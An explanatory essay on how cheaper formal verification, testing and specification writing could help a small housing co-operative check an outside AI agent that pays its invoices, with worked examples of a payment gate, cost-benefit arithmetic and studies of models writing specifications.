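# Cheaper software verification for communities that deal with automated agents

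## What a community can and cannot verify about an agent

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do, for every input the statement covers. Engineers have mostly used it for research projects and a few critical systems, including an operating system kernel and a C compiler, because the proofs require rare expertise and a lot of work. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to change because language models are becoming able to write the proofs.

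An agent is a language model together with the software that runs it, the tools it can use and the permissions it holds. Small organisations such as town offices and open-source projects increasingly deal with agents that other people built and run, and they can rarely check what those agents do. The benefit of cheaper proofs depends on what a proof about an agent can cover.

In an invented case, a housing co-operative of 200 households with a volunteer treasurer receives about sixty invoices a month from suppliers such as plumbers, an insurer and the firm that services the lifts. The board signs a contract with an outside company whose agent reads the invoices as they arrive by email, compares each with the work orders and pays from the co-operative's bank account. The board sets two rules: the agent pays only suppliers on a board-approved list, and it never pays more than €5,000 on one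 invoice without the treasurer's signature. The board can judge the agent only by the contract and a demonstration.

The board's "agent" has four parts. The model is a very large file of numbers that turns text into more text, in this case an invoice into a proposed payment. The company may well rent it from another firm. Ordinary software fetches the email, passes the invoice to the model, reads the reply and sends an instruction to the bank. The permissions are the mailbox password and the bank credential, with any limits the bank attaches to it. The fourth part is the machine all of this runs on, probably in a data centre that no member of the co-operative will ever visit.

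The board would like to rely on five separate claims:

1. The code has a stated property. For instance, it never sends the bank an unsigned payment above €5,000.
2. The running program comes from that code, and not from an older or altered version.
3. That program is running on the machine that answers when the co-operative connects.
4. The model named in the contract produced the output.
5. The resulting conduct is acceptable: the agent pays what the co-operative owes and holds back what looks wrong.

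Each of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold. The company could publish correct code but run an older version, or run the right version but secretly switch to a cheaper model. Even if every technical detail is in order, the agent could still pay a convincing forged bill for a plumber's visit that never happened.

### Proof, for the code

Suppose a small function f in the company's software takes the amount on an invoice, r, and returns the amount that the agent may pay without a signature. If r is at most the limit L, which is €5,000, f returns r; otherwise it returns 0 and the invoice goes to the treasurer. The board's rule can then be written as f(r) ≤ L for every r. This is a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a program must or must not do.

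Testing checks the function on individual values of r. If the software stores amounts in cents as a 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, and a computer running a million tests a second would need nearly 600,000 years to try them all. A two-line proof covers every value. If r ≤ L, the function returns r, which is within the limit. If r > L, it returns 0, which is also within the limit. Now suppose a programmer left in a line from an old demonstration that lets exactly €77,777.77 pass. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but the proof would fail because the result in this additional case exceeds L.

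A formal proof is an argument written in a language so strict that a computer can confirm every step. A small program called the proof checker does this and either accepts or rejects the finished proof. (In Lean, a system that comes up often in this field, the core of the checker is called the kernel.) Testing is still useful alongside proof. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, an essay on what verification can deliver, recommends using the same specification for both, starting with random tests because they find counterexamples with little effort, and then moving on to the proof.

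### Evidence for the build, the machine and the model

A proof usually covers a program's source code, but the computer runs a separate file that a compiler makes from that source. So far the co-operative has only the company's word that the file it runs was compiled from the source in the proof. A reproducible build provides better evidence. The company sets up its compilation so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, and an outsider repeats the compilation and compares the two files.

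Hardware can help the co-operative check whether that file is running on the computer that handles its money. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates running code from whoever operates the machine. The TEE can produce a remote attestation, a signed report that others can use to check remotely which code the machine loaded.

The strongest evidence of which model an agent used is provable inference, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, compares this with running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The proof requires no trust beyond mathematics, but its computational overhead is so extreme that it limits the size of model one can check. A TEE is fast and works with the broadest range of models, but the user has to trust the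 chip's manufacturer. Neither method shows whether the model did its job well. If the model accepts a forged invoice, a valid certificate proves only that this model made the mistake.

### Conduct, which nobody can yet prove

When an agent runs on a large language model, no current method can prove that its conduct is acceptable. Part of the difficulty is stating what to prove. Whether an agent has followed the instruction "Pay what we owe" may depend on whether someone repaired the lift, which is not a fact about any of the programs involved. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker raises the same problem with a much larger goal, formally proving that synthesised DNA is safe for humans. The speaker estimates that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but broadly likes the idea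 of using AI to build verified tools and software, where the proof concerns a fact about code.

The model itself is also hard to verify. A proof about ordinary software follows the structure that programmers gave it, as the two-line proof above followed the two branches of the function. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so there is no programmer-written branch for forged invoices that a proof could follow. The board can gather useful evidence about the agent's conduct from trials, logs and spot checks by the treasurer, but this evidence covers only a sample of that conduct.

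*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents carry cryptographic certificates of correct behaviour. It addresses almost exactly the co-operative's position, that of dealing with agents it did not build and may not be able to inspect. The underlying cryptography convinces a verifier that a stated mathematical relation holds. A certificate can therefore show that a payment was at most €5,000, but not that it was sensible, at least until someone finds a way to define "sensible" mathematically. The treasurer still has to judge the parts of good conduct that people cannot state exactly.

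### Finding a proof is hard, checking one is mechanical

The hope that a small community could benefit from any of this rests on an asymmetry. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Four rules constrain two yes-or-no facts, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The claim is that no combination satisfies all four conditions. Many security claims have this form, such as "no attack path exists" or "no input violates the policy". One example is enough to prove that a solution exists, but no single example can prove that none does. Trying all four combinations of two true-or-false facts is easy, but 300 such facts have 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

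A certificate avoids this problem by recording the reasoning. Its first step cites rules 1 and 2 to show that x must be true, because if x were false, rule 1 would force y to be true and rule 2 would then fail. Its last step uses that result and rules 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction, because if x is true, rule 3 forces y to be true and rule 4 then fails. A powerful solver can take a long time to find these steps in a large problem, but a checker can confirm them by looking up the cited rules one after another. Because the checker never searches, it can be small enough for engineers to verify it too.

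*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* argues that when strangers exchange programs, the writer should supply a proof of the properties of interest and the recipient should check it. George Necula's doctoral thesis introduced the term proof-carrying code for this approach. The recipient could in principle analyse the program alone, but no general procedure can decide most properties of interest for every program, and the writer understands the code far better. A digital signature is a much weaker safeguard, because it establishes only who sent the code. The essay cites the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in narrow circumstances related to bitcoin. Checking the maintainer's signature would not have helped, because the maintainer was the attacker.

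It also doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. A language model may produce an invalid proof, but as Kleppmann points out, the checker will reject it and the model has to try again. The co-operative could therefore accept a proof from the company it is checking, which would be unreasonable for almost any other kind of reference.

### Trust moves to other places

Once a checker has accepted the proof about the €5,000 limit, the board no longer has to trust the company's programmers on that point. Instead, it has to trust everything that must be right for the check to mean anything, including the checker, the compiler, the hardware, the specification and the assumptions behind it. Together, these are usually called the trusted base.

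That list mixes trust in the checking mechanism with trust in one's own knowledge of the setting. For example, members can inspect the seal on the ballot box at the co-operative's annual vote, but even if the seal is intact, the result can still be wrong if the voter roll includes a family that has moved out.

The verification mechanism is never beyond doubt. In Philipp's system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and each piece of software comes with a "trust manifest" that lists what its user must still trust. The system still relies on a proof assistant's kernel, two compilers, the programs that read input files and the people who review specifications. Philipp does not consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine. He also reports soundness defects, which can let a tool accept a false claim, in three proof checkers and five solvers. According to the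 newsletter Computer Things, only the richest countries could verify the whole chain, down to the manufacture of the chip.

Still, it helps to reduce how much a community has to trust. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, runs on an operating system and a processor that probably nobody has verified. But *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* reports that when the computer scientist John Regehr and his students tested C compilers with random programs, they found very large numbers of bugs in the standard compilers and very few in CompCert, none of them in the part that the proof covers.

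It is harder for a community to know the setting in which an agent runs. Suppose a supplier splits a €12,000 bill into three invoices of €4,000. The agent pays all three without a signature, and the proven property holds for each payment. Or suppose the company keeps a second bank credential for its support staff, and payments made with it don't go through the proven code. Specialists can overlook the setting too. The essay that reports the CompCert tests also describes Paul Kocher's discovery that someone can work out a device's secret keys from how much power it uses or how long it takes. Such a device would have leaked its keys even if a valid proof showed that it always computed the right output.

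In the conference talk *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) argues that anyone interested should be able to compare the definitions inside a proof system with what they know themselves. He recommends starting with programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages. This approach suits the co-operative. Experts anywhere can find and fix flaws in a proof checker, which benefits every user, but only the co-operative's members have the local knowledge needed to check the definitions, such as which suppliers in the building tend to bill in instalments.

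### Who expects cheap checks to widen trust

Kleppmann's prediction is about software quality. The idea that cheap verification would let people deal with more strangers comes from other writers, who give differing reasons for it.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that without verification, the mere possibility of a hidden backdoor makes people fall back on asking whether someone they trust built a system, which excludes outsiders. His essay appeared in September 2025 and was reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Steve Omohundro, writing on the forum LessWrong, thinks society will trust self-driving cars only if manufacturers provide safety analyses as certificates that a machine can check.

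*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* makes the most direct argument from proofs. If a recipient can check code without trusting its source, then agents can buy improvements from one another, even from competitors, and the essay imagines a global market in these improvements. It also warns that choosing the right specification remains hard. The same reasoning applies to the co-operative's payment software, where a proof from an unknown firm would be as good as one from a famous firm, but not to the model that reads the invoices, so an unknown firm is still at a disadvantage there.

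Being able to read the other side's rules may also help less than expected. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) prove several counterintuitive results about how software agents and human institutions will treat each other when they can inspect each other's code or bylaws.

*Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out the largest commitment to the idea, a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA's page for the programme puts its backing at nearly £50m. *Scaling Trust* argues that agents could cut the cost of finding partners and of negotiating and enforcing agreements, so that people could safely deal with more parties. One of its examples involves organisations close in scale to the co-operative. Sharing sensitive data under privacy guarantees now takes bespoke contracts and specialist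 cryptography, which a large pharmaceutical company can afford but a clinic or small research team cannot. However, the argument rests mainly on cryptography and secure hardware, and theorem provers are only one of several approaches, so cheaper proofs support only part of it. By ARIA's own account, the cryptography is not yet practical for many applications, and the hardware is practical but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA also sets aside whether an agent faithfully pursues its user's wishes, because it thinks work on secure dealings can start with agents that do not.

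## Deciding what to check and by which method

A board with a few hundred euros for checks must first decide which parts of an agent to check. It can start by listing everything between an incoming invoice and the bank, and noting what would happen if each part alone did the wrong thing.

### Ranking the parts by the harm a fault could do

For the co-operative, the list might look like this. The amounts are invented and assume that the agent can reach an account holding €60,000.

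| Part | What a fault could do | Largest plausible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule (approved list and €5,000 limit) | Send any amount to anyone | €60,000 |
| Access check on the page where suppliers keep their details | Let a stranger change a supplier's account number | Every payment to that supplier until someone notices |
| Software that opens invoice files | Let the sender of a malformed file take over the machine | €60,000 and the mailbox |
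| Cryptography that protects the bank credential | Reveal the credential | €60,000 |
| Model that reads the invoices | Propose payment of a forged bill | €5,000 per invoice |
| Monthly summary for the board | Get a total wrong | An hour of the treasurer's time |

The list of things to check should include those that people don't usually think of as part of the agent, such as the support staff's passwords. In April 2026, attackers stole $292 million from a bridge run by the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, found that every on-chain component auditors had examined worked as specified, and that the attackers got in through the operational systems around those components.

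The board should estimate the losses itself, even if a model finds the faults, because a fault's severity depends on how people use the software, which is rarely clear from the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model's severity rating was wrong for 14 of 27 findings, and 13 of those ratings were too high.

The first four parts in the table are small and fixed, and they should be checked before the rest. Every payment passes through the payment rule, so one fault there exposes the whole account. The rule fits in a sentence and its code perhaps on a page. Neither changes often, so a check stays valid for a long time. By contrast, the company may replace the model that reads invoices at any time, and nobody can state exactly what that model should do.

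Access checks are a common weak point. The security vendor Sweet Security attacked the live systems of 41 US companies with their permission and confirmed 230 ways to break in, as it describes in Help Net Security's *The attacks that worked in 2026 didn’t break anything* (2026). Access-control failures made up 43% of the 230, compared with 7% for injection, the malformed-input attack that most security programmes were built to stop. In a typical case, a customer of a billing portal opens one of their own invoices, changes the invoice number in the request and receives someone else's invoice. Nothing crashes and the logs look normal, because the portal has no check that the invoice belongs to the customer.

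File-reading software matters because anyone who knows the co-operative's email address can send it a file. Faults in cryptography are hard to notice, since scrambled data looks much the same whether the key is strong or weak. The company should use a well-known library for each, and somebody may already have proved some of that library's properties. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

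Removing a part is cheaper still. If suppliers can phone the treasurer to change their details, the co-operative doesn't need the web page or its access check. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls reducing the attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach) "the one thing that reliably works" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*).

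### What each method establishes

| Method | How it works | What it establishes if it finds nothing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | Someone reads the code and looks for mistakes | One reader saw no fault | Skilled hours, again after each change |
| Review by a language model | A model reads the code and reports suspected mistakes | That model, with those instructions, saw no fault | A few dollars at most, plus time to sort the findings |
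| Property-based testing | Someone states a general rule and software tries many generated inputs against it | The rule held for those inputs | Stating the rule |
| Fuzzing | Software feeds the program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs | Those inputs caused no crash | Computer time |
| Model checking | Software explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach | The rule holds throughout the model | Expert time to build the model |
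| Formal proof | A proof checker confirms an argument about the code | The rule holds for every input the specification covers, if the trusted base is sound | The specification, the proof and their upkeep |

Human review is less consistent than people often assume. The research organisation METR asked experienced maintainers to judge code changes without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. But people bring knowledge that isn't in any file. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, Danjou leaves line-by-line review to agents but says he can never hand over what his company knows and never wrote down.

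A model's review is very cheap. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives median costs of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90 per review for three levels of GitHub's service. GitHub estimates that the three levels catch 57%, 61% and 67% of issues, so the top level costs about forty times as much as the bottom one and catches ten percentage points more. All these figures come from GitHub, which sells the service. GitHub also uses a benchmark to develop it. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), the benchmark's list of known issues comes from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. A reviewer isn't marked down for missing a bug that all of these missed, so scores on the benchmark are probably too high.

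Sorting the findings takes longer than producing them. Help Net Security reports that when the security company Forescout studied networking software, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80 more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, analysed 34 vulnerability reports from Anthropic, 19 of which weren't vulnerabilities.

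Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but software can pay €77,777.77 to a stranger without crashing. To catch that, the tester needs an expected result to compare with the actual one. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) considers comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms. That answer has to come from outside the code. @IT's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る？*, a Japanese article on replacing old systems that lack a specification, warns that an AI deriving tests from existing code treats the code's current behaviour as correct, including its bugs.

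Model checking suits faults that depend on timing. Suppose two copies of the payment program receive the same invoice. Each checks whether anyone has paid it, then pays and records the payment in a single step. The four steps can interleave in six orders, and in four of them both copies check before either pays, so the co-operative pays twice. The gap between checking and paying may last a few milliseconds, and ordinary tests could miss the fault for years, but a model checker tries all six orders. SQLite, a very widely used database, had a timing fault of this general kind from 2010 until 2026. Antithesis, a testing company, quotes SQLite's developers as saying they could trigger it only by adding special testing logic.

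Proof covers the most inputs, but the other methods are still useful afterwards. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. According to an explanation quoted by jmason.ie (2026), both bugs found in this experiment were outside the proofs, because the memory error was in the trusted base and the other bug, which let an attacker make the program unavailable, came from a missing specification. Category Labs is verifying the Monad blockchain and began with the parts it considered riskiest. One of its code-level proofs exposed a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed, but proving a model of the design can miss faults where the actual code differs from the model.

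### What stating the rule adds

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without visibly failing. The methods are code review, informal correctness proofs, fuzzing with the model's help, and symbolic execution. In an informal proof, the model reasons about whether the code is correct without a proof checker to confirm the argument. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values, collects the condition at each branch, and solves for an input that reaches that branch.

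Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment on 21 known bugs from four open-source projects: nine from SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and ran each method three times per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

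When the model had to work out the rule from the code, code review found 11 of the 21 bugs, informal proofs found 8, and fuzzing and symbolic execution found none. When the researchers supplied the rule, code review found 20, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found only one. In the symbolic execution trial, the model spotted 13 bugs by reading the code, but the engine confirmed only two.

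The rule mattered much more than the choice between the two best methods, neither of which used a formal proof. It helped one find nine more bugs and the other thirteen more. A smaller experiment outside Anthropic, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, is consistent with this. It had five models write code prone to ten common failures and then review it, over 3,000 trials. The models caught the critical failure 13% of the time when simply asked to review the code, and every time when asked what would happen in the situation that triggers it.

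The gain may be smaller in practice for several reasons. Anthropic tested its own models, and 17 of the 21 bugs came from just two projects. Some models had probably seen the older bugs in training, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing the code. Memory can't explain all the results, because Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. More importantly for a community, the researchers knew which rule each bug broke and supplied that rule, while a board writing its rules in advance has to guess which ones matter.

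The co-operative should write down its rules anyway, because making a list takes one evening. It already has the approved list and the €5,000 limit, and the example of the two programs suggests a third rule, that the agent never pays the same invoice twice. Human and machine reviewers can work from the written rules before anyone turns them into a formal specification.

Property-based testing can turn such a sentence directly into a test. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), another study with authors from Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.1 to infer rules from the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, then write and run tests of those rules. One test checked that a random-number function in the numerical library NumPy never returns a negative number. The function sometimes did, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

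*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that produced 984 bug reports for about $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid, though their initial agreement was fairly weak (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If 56% of all the reports are valid, each valid bug cost $9.93, not counting human time. In a later phase, experts checked the most serious reports, taking an average of one hour per bug. If every report took an hour at €80, checking alone would cost over €140 per valid bug. Ranking the reports first helps, since 18 of the 21 with the top score were valid.

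The agent also reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. It had reasonably inferred that the date should always be a Sunday, but the maintainers replied that they intended this behavior because the function also covers the older Julian calendar.

### When a check is worth its price

Kleppmann explains the rarity of formal verification by comparing two costs: for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proof. A single community can apply the same comparison to any check. Let p be the chance that a fault causes a loss in a given year, L the size of the loss, s the share of that risk the check removes, and C the yearly cost of the check, including repeats after changes and time spent on false alarms. The check is worth buying if

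p × L × s > C.

Suppose the co-operative puts the yearly chance of a serious fault in the payment rule at 2% and the loss at €60,000. The risk is then €1,200 a year. With invented prices and effects, three possible checks compare as follows:

| Check | Share of risk removed | Saving per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests | 70% | €840 | €150 |
| Review by a hired programmer | 50% | €600 | €400 |
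| Formal proof | 95% | €1,140 | €2,000 |

Considered separately, the tests and the review each pass the rule, and the proof fails it. But the checks overlap, so after buying one, the board has to apply the rule again to the remaining risk. After the tests, that risk is €360 a year. If the programmer catches half of the remaining faults, the review saves €180 a year and is no longer worth its €400 cost. The proof would cut the risk from €360 to €60, so it is worth at most €300 a year to this co-operative.

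The proof can be worth buying when the possible loss is larger. If the agent could also reach a €900,000 fund for a new roof, the same 2% would mean a risk of €18,000 a year. The tests would reduce that to €5,400 and the proof would reduce it further to €900, a saving of €4,500 for €2,000. But the board could instead move the roof fund to an account the agent can't reach. This costs almost nothing, and the proof would then no longer be worth buying.

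For the model that reads the invoices, s is zero for a proof of good conduct because no such proof exists. A spot check may still be worth its cost. If the yearly chance of a forged €3,000 bill is 20%, the expected loss is €600 a year. A treasurer who spends an hour a month on checks and catches 60% of forgeries saves an expected €360 a year, slightly more than the €300 that twelve hours cost at €25 each.

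The least certain number in this calculation is p, which no board knows. A board can still work out how large p would have to be to justify a check. With the tests already in place, the €2,000 proof pays for itself only if p is above about 13%, or more than one serious fault every seven or eight years. Members can discuss whether that is likely more easily than they can defend a figure of 2%.

The rule is also based only on the average loss. If losing €60,000 would bankrupt the co-operative, the board may reasonably pay more than the rule allows, as people do for fire insurance. L also covers only the part of the loss that the co-operative bears. Kleppmann suggests that bugs persist partly because the losses fall on users rather than developers. A contract that obliges the company to refund wrong payments would lower L for the co-operative and give the company a reason to buy the proof itself.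 Co-operatives could also share the price of a proof. If ten of them used the same payment code and split the €2,000, each would pay €200 for a proof that saves it €300.

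## Writing the specification and testing whether it says what people mean

The board has written down its rules, but nobody can prove anything about them until each rule has only one meaning. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would keep one 2 and others would remove both. A programmer might ask which is meant, but a language model tends to pick one interpretation and write plausible code for it.

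### The payment rule in words and symbols

Suppose the co-operative wants a permission gate, ordinary software between the agent and the bank that releases or refuses each payment by fixed rules. The board writes:

*The gate may release a payment only if the payee is approved, the amount is within the limit of €5,000, and the month's total stays under a cap of €40,000.*

Any payment the gate refuses goes to the treasurer, who can make it by hand. In symbols, a first version looks like this:

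```
release(p)  →  payee(p) ∈ A  ∧  amount(p) ≤ L  ∧  S + amount(p) ≤ C
```

Here p is a proposed payment, A is the approved list, L is the limit, C is the cap, and S is the total the gate has already released this month. ∈ means "is in", ∧ means "and", and ≤ means "is at most". The arrow means "only if", so the right side must be true whenever the left side is. The phrase "under a cap" doesn't make clear whether a month's total may be exactly €40,000. Writing the formula settles this, because ≤ permits it.

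### Breaking the rule and repairing it

On the first of the month, an approved supplier sends a credit note, and the model passes it on as a payment of −€20,000. The gate releases it because the amount is less than €5,000. The bank will probably reject the payment, but S has fallen to −€20,000, so the agent can now pay out €60,000, everything in the account, before S reaches the cap. Requiring amount(p) > 0 and leaving credit notes to the treasurer fixes this.

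The supplier who splits a €12,000 bill into three invoices of €4,000 still gets past the limit. To stop this, the gate can add each new payment to what it has paid the same payee over the past 30 days and apply the limit to the total. This also covers single payments, because every amount must now be positive, so earlier payments can't lower the total. But if a roofer does two legitimate €3,000 jobs in a month, the second invoice goes to the treasurer. A limit per job would be fairer, but the gate would then depend on the model it is supposed to restrain, because the model decides which invoices belong to one job.

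Next, a foreign firm bills £4,900. That is worth more than €5,000, but the formula ignores the currency and compares 4,900 with 5,000. The gate could convert the amount, but then the board would have to trust an exchange rate and whoever supplies it. It is simpler to accept only euros. The board also fixes the unit as whole cents, so that no part of the software can treat €5,000 as 5,000 cents.

Two simultaneous requests can push payments over the cap because of the same gap between checking and paying that could make the co-operative pay one invoice twice. If the gate has released €37,000 this month and two copies of it each release another €2,000, the total becomes €41,000, even though each payment satisfied the formula for the value of S that its copy had read. The fix is to replace S with a history H, the list of all payments released so far, and to make the gate finish one request and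 update H before starting the next. The history also lets the board state its earlier rule that the agent never pays the same invoice twice.

A gate that refuses every payment satisfies every version so far, because they all only limit when the gate may release a payment. A proof checker would accept the proof, but the plumber would never get paid. Replacing → with ↔, which means "if and only if", requires the gate to release every payment that meets the conditions. If the treasurer suspects fraud and wants to stop all payments for a day, a gate with a pause button would then violate the specification unless the board includes the button in it.

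The final version is:

```
gate(H, p) = release   ↔   all seven conditions below hold
new H = H followed by p    if the gate releases p
new H = H                  if the gate refuses p
```

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| paused = no | The treasurer has not stopped payments |
| currency(p) = EUR | The payment is in euros |
| amount(p) > 0 | The amount is positive, in whole cents |
| payee(p) ∈ A | The payee is on the approved list |
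| invoice(p) ∉ invoices(H) | The gate has not already paid this supplier's invoice with this number |
| paid(H, payee(p)) + amount(p) ≤ L | Payments to this payee over 30 days stay within €5,000 |
| month(H) + amount(p) ≤ C | Payments this calendar month stay within €40,000 |

The total starts each month at zero. A refusal leaves it unchanged, and a release adds an amount only if the result is at most the monthly cap, C. The total therefore never exceeds C, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order.

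Some gaps remain. A supplier can wait 31 days to send the second half of a bill, and the model may misread an invoice number, which would let a duplicate through the gate. The board can accept these risks, but it should know about them.

### Four ways to test a specification

Lahiri argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Tests can at least put the question in a form the user can answer.

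The easiest test is a list of concrete examples, and every member can help to write it. The board might agree on these six:

| Request, in euros from or to a listed firm unless stated | Agreed answer |
|---|---|
| Plumber, €300, an ordinary month | Release |
| Insurer, exactly €5,000, nothing else in 30 days | Release |
| Gardener, €900, month's total at €39,100 | Release |
| Unlisted firm, €20 | Refuse |
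| Lift firm, second €4,000 invoice in a week | Refuse |
| Plumber, an invoice the gate has already paid | Refuse |

Lahiri describes how to score a specification against such a list before anyone writes the program. The specification is sound for these examples if it permits every agreed answer. To measure completeness, the tester changes each answer to a wrong one and counts how many of these wrong answers the specification rejects. With the seven conditions and the one-way arrow, the specification rejects a wrong "release" in the last three rows but permits a wrong "refuse" in the first three, so its completeness is 3 out of 6. Replacing the one-way arrow with ↔ raises its completeness to 6 out of 6.

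Experts miss this kind of fault too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by the model GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The repair, like the board's, was to replace a one-way arrow with a two-way arrow.

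Members have limited time, so it helps to ask them about the examples most likely to reveal a misunderstanding. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but a treasurer could answer the same sort of question about invoices.

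Programmers can also test the specification with deliberately faulty programs. They take a working gate and break it in one place at a time, for instance by making it skip the approved list or fail to record a payment. The specification should reject every broken version, and if one passes, a condition is probably missing. Lahiri notes that the test is only as good as the resemblance between these mistakes and the ones people and models actually make. Members can't write the faulty programs, but they can suggest mistakes to include, and a treasurer will have seen many real ones.

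In a back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the board's original wording turns the symbols back into plain language, and the members compare the result with the original. A language model can do the translating. The members should also ask it for consequences of the specification, such as the largest sum one supplier could receive in a year, because a misplaced bracket can go unnoticed in a smooth paraphrase. Lahiri lists plain-language explanations of formal properties among the open problems, so the board shouldn't rely on this test alone.

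The last test is to have someone who hasn't seen the first specification write a second one. Suppose one member counts payments the treasurer makes by hand towards the monthly cap and another doesn't. If the gate has paid €35,000 and the treasurer €6,000, the first member's version rejects a €100 invoice and the second's allows it. Neither member has made a mistake, and the board has to decide which rule it meant. Comparing two formal versions for every possible request takes a specialist or a model, but any member can write a version in words and help to settle the differences.

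Lahiri's broader proposal, intent formalization, is to have software translate informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. These specifications vary widely in strength. The weakest are single examples, followed by conditions that a program checks while it runs, then logical statements that a verifier proves for all inputs. The strongest are written in special-purpose languages and are complete enough for software to generate the program from them. A community can therefore begin with the six examples and add more later.

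He cites encouraging results across this range. Conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, and a system called 3DGen produced verified software for reading 20 network formats. Much of this evidence comes from Lahiri and his colleagues at Microsoft Research, and most of it concerns small, self-contained functions. He says the unsolved problems include concurrency and data that change over time, which caused the gate's fault when handling two requests at once.

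### How well models write specifications

The benchmark *CLEVER* (2025), by Thakur, Lee and colleagues, amounts to a large trial of the second-specification test. It contains 161 small programming problems, each with a description in English and a hidden reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A model has to write its own specification from the description, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed all four steps for only one problem.

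In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three newer systems on the benchmark, all of which could use Lean's tools and correct their own errors. Claude Code made up to three attempts at each specification, and the others made two.

| System | Valid specifications | Proved equivalent to the reference | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) | 59 (36.6%) |
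| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) | 56 (34.8%) |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) | 35 (21.7%) |

"Valid" means that the system, while attempting the equivalence proof, judged its specification a fair reading of the English. The researchers inspected these judgements for Claude Code, but they are weaker evidence than a proof. The gap between the first two columns comes mostly from the references. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong references for 80 of the 161 problems, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 13 more problems, the reference was sound but the English also permitted another reading. Asking Claude Code to list every reasonable reading barely helped. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 matched a reference.

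Many of the human errors were small slips in notation. In 15 references the author wrote "and" where "if … then" belonged. The same slip in the board's rule would turn "if the gate releases a payment, it is in euros" into "the gate releases every payment, and every payment is in euros". No gate can satisfy the second version, because someone may send it an invoice in pounds. Another 12 references lacked brackets, so Lean grouped the conditions differently than the author intended.

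Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be worthless. In the benchmark, two specifications count as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, which is also true when no program can satisfy either. Claude Code produced two proofs of this kind. The researchers suggest requiring at least one program that satisfies each specification, and the co-operative could ask for the same.

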